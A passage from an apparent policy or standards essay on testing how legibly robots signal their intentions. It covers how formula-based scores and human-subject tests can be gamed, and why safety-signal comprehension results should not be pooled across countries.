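Legibility tests will probably be exploited, and those based on formulas are especially easy to exploit. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues compared their controller with their own reconstruction of an earlier method that always steers away from the wrong target. In a room where the robot's destination was already clear, the earlier method got by far the highest score for keeping its distance, but its paths were on average about as long as the longest in the training data. A planner that maximises the legibility score without a limit on path cost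 has the same fault.

Tests with people are harder to game, but it can still be done. A company could test a robot with adjustable legibility at its clearest setting, then deploy it at a faster one. A design could also pass by luck. One that misleads exactly 1% of people has about a 5% chance of passing each time, so a company that privately tested it 14 times would have an even chance of at least one pass. An outside tester should therefore choose the scenes, use the software and settings that customers will get, and count every attempt. Optimising for such a test would be fine, because the easiest way to pass would be to make a robot that people read correctly.

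#### Cultures read cues differently

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for cultural differences, and more than four fifths of the participants in each of the Munich studies came from European countries. Goyal and colleagues, whose robot signalled which side of a hallway it would take, call for studies in places where people have other customs for passing each other.

ISO 9186-1, a comprehension test for graphical symbols, includes a clause on combining results from different countries (ISO, 2014). For a robot's safety signals, combining results could hide dangerous misreadings. If nobody in one country misreads a turn light and one person in 30 does in another, the pooled rate might look tolerable even though pedestrians in the second country step the wrong way. A maker should have to pass the test separately in each country where it sells the robot. The permitted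 rate of dangerous misreadings can be the same everywhere, even if the light, the words or the gesture has to change.
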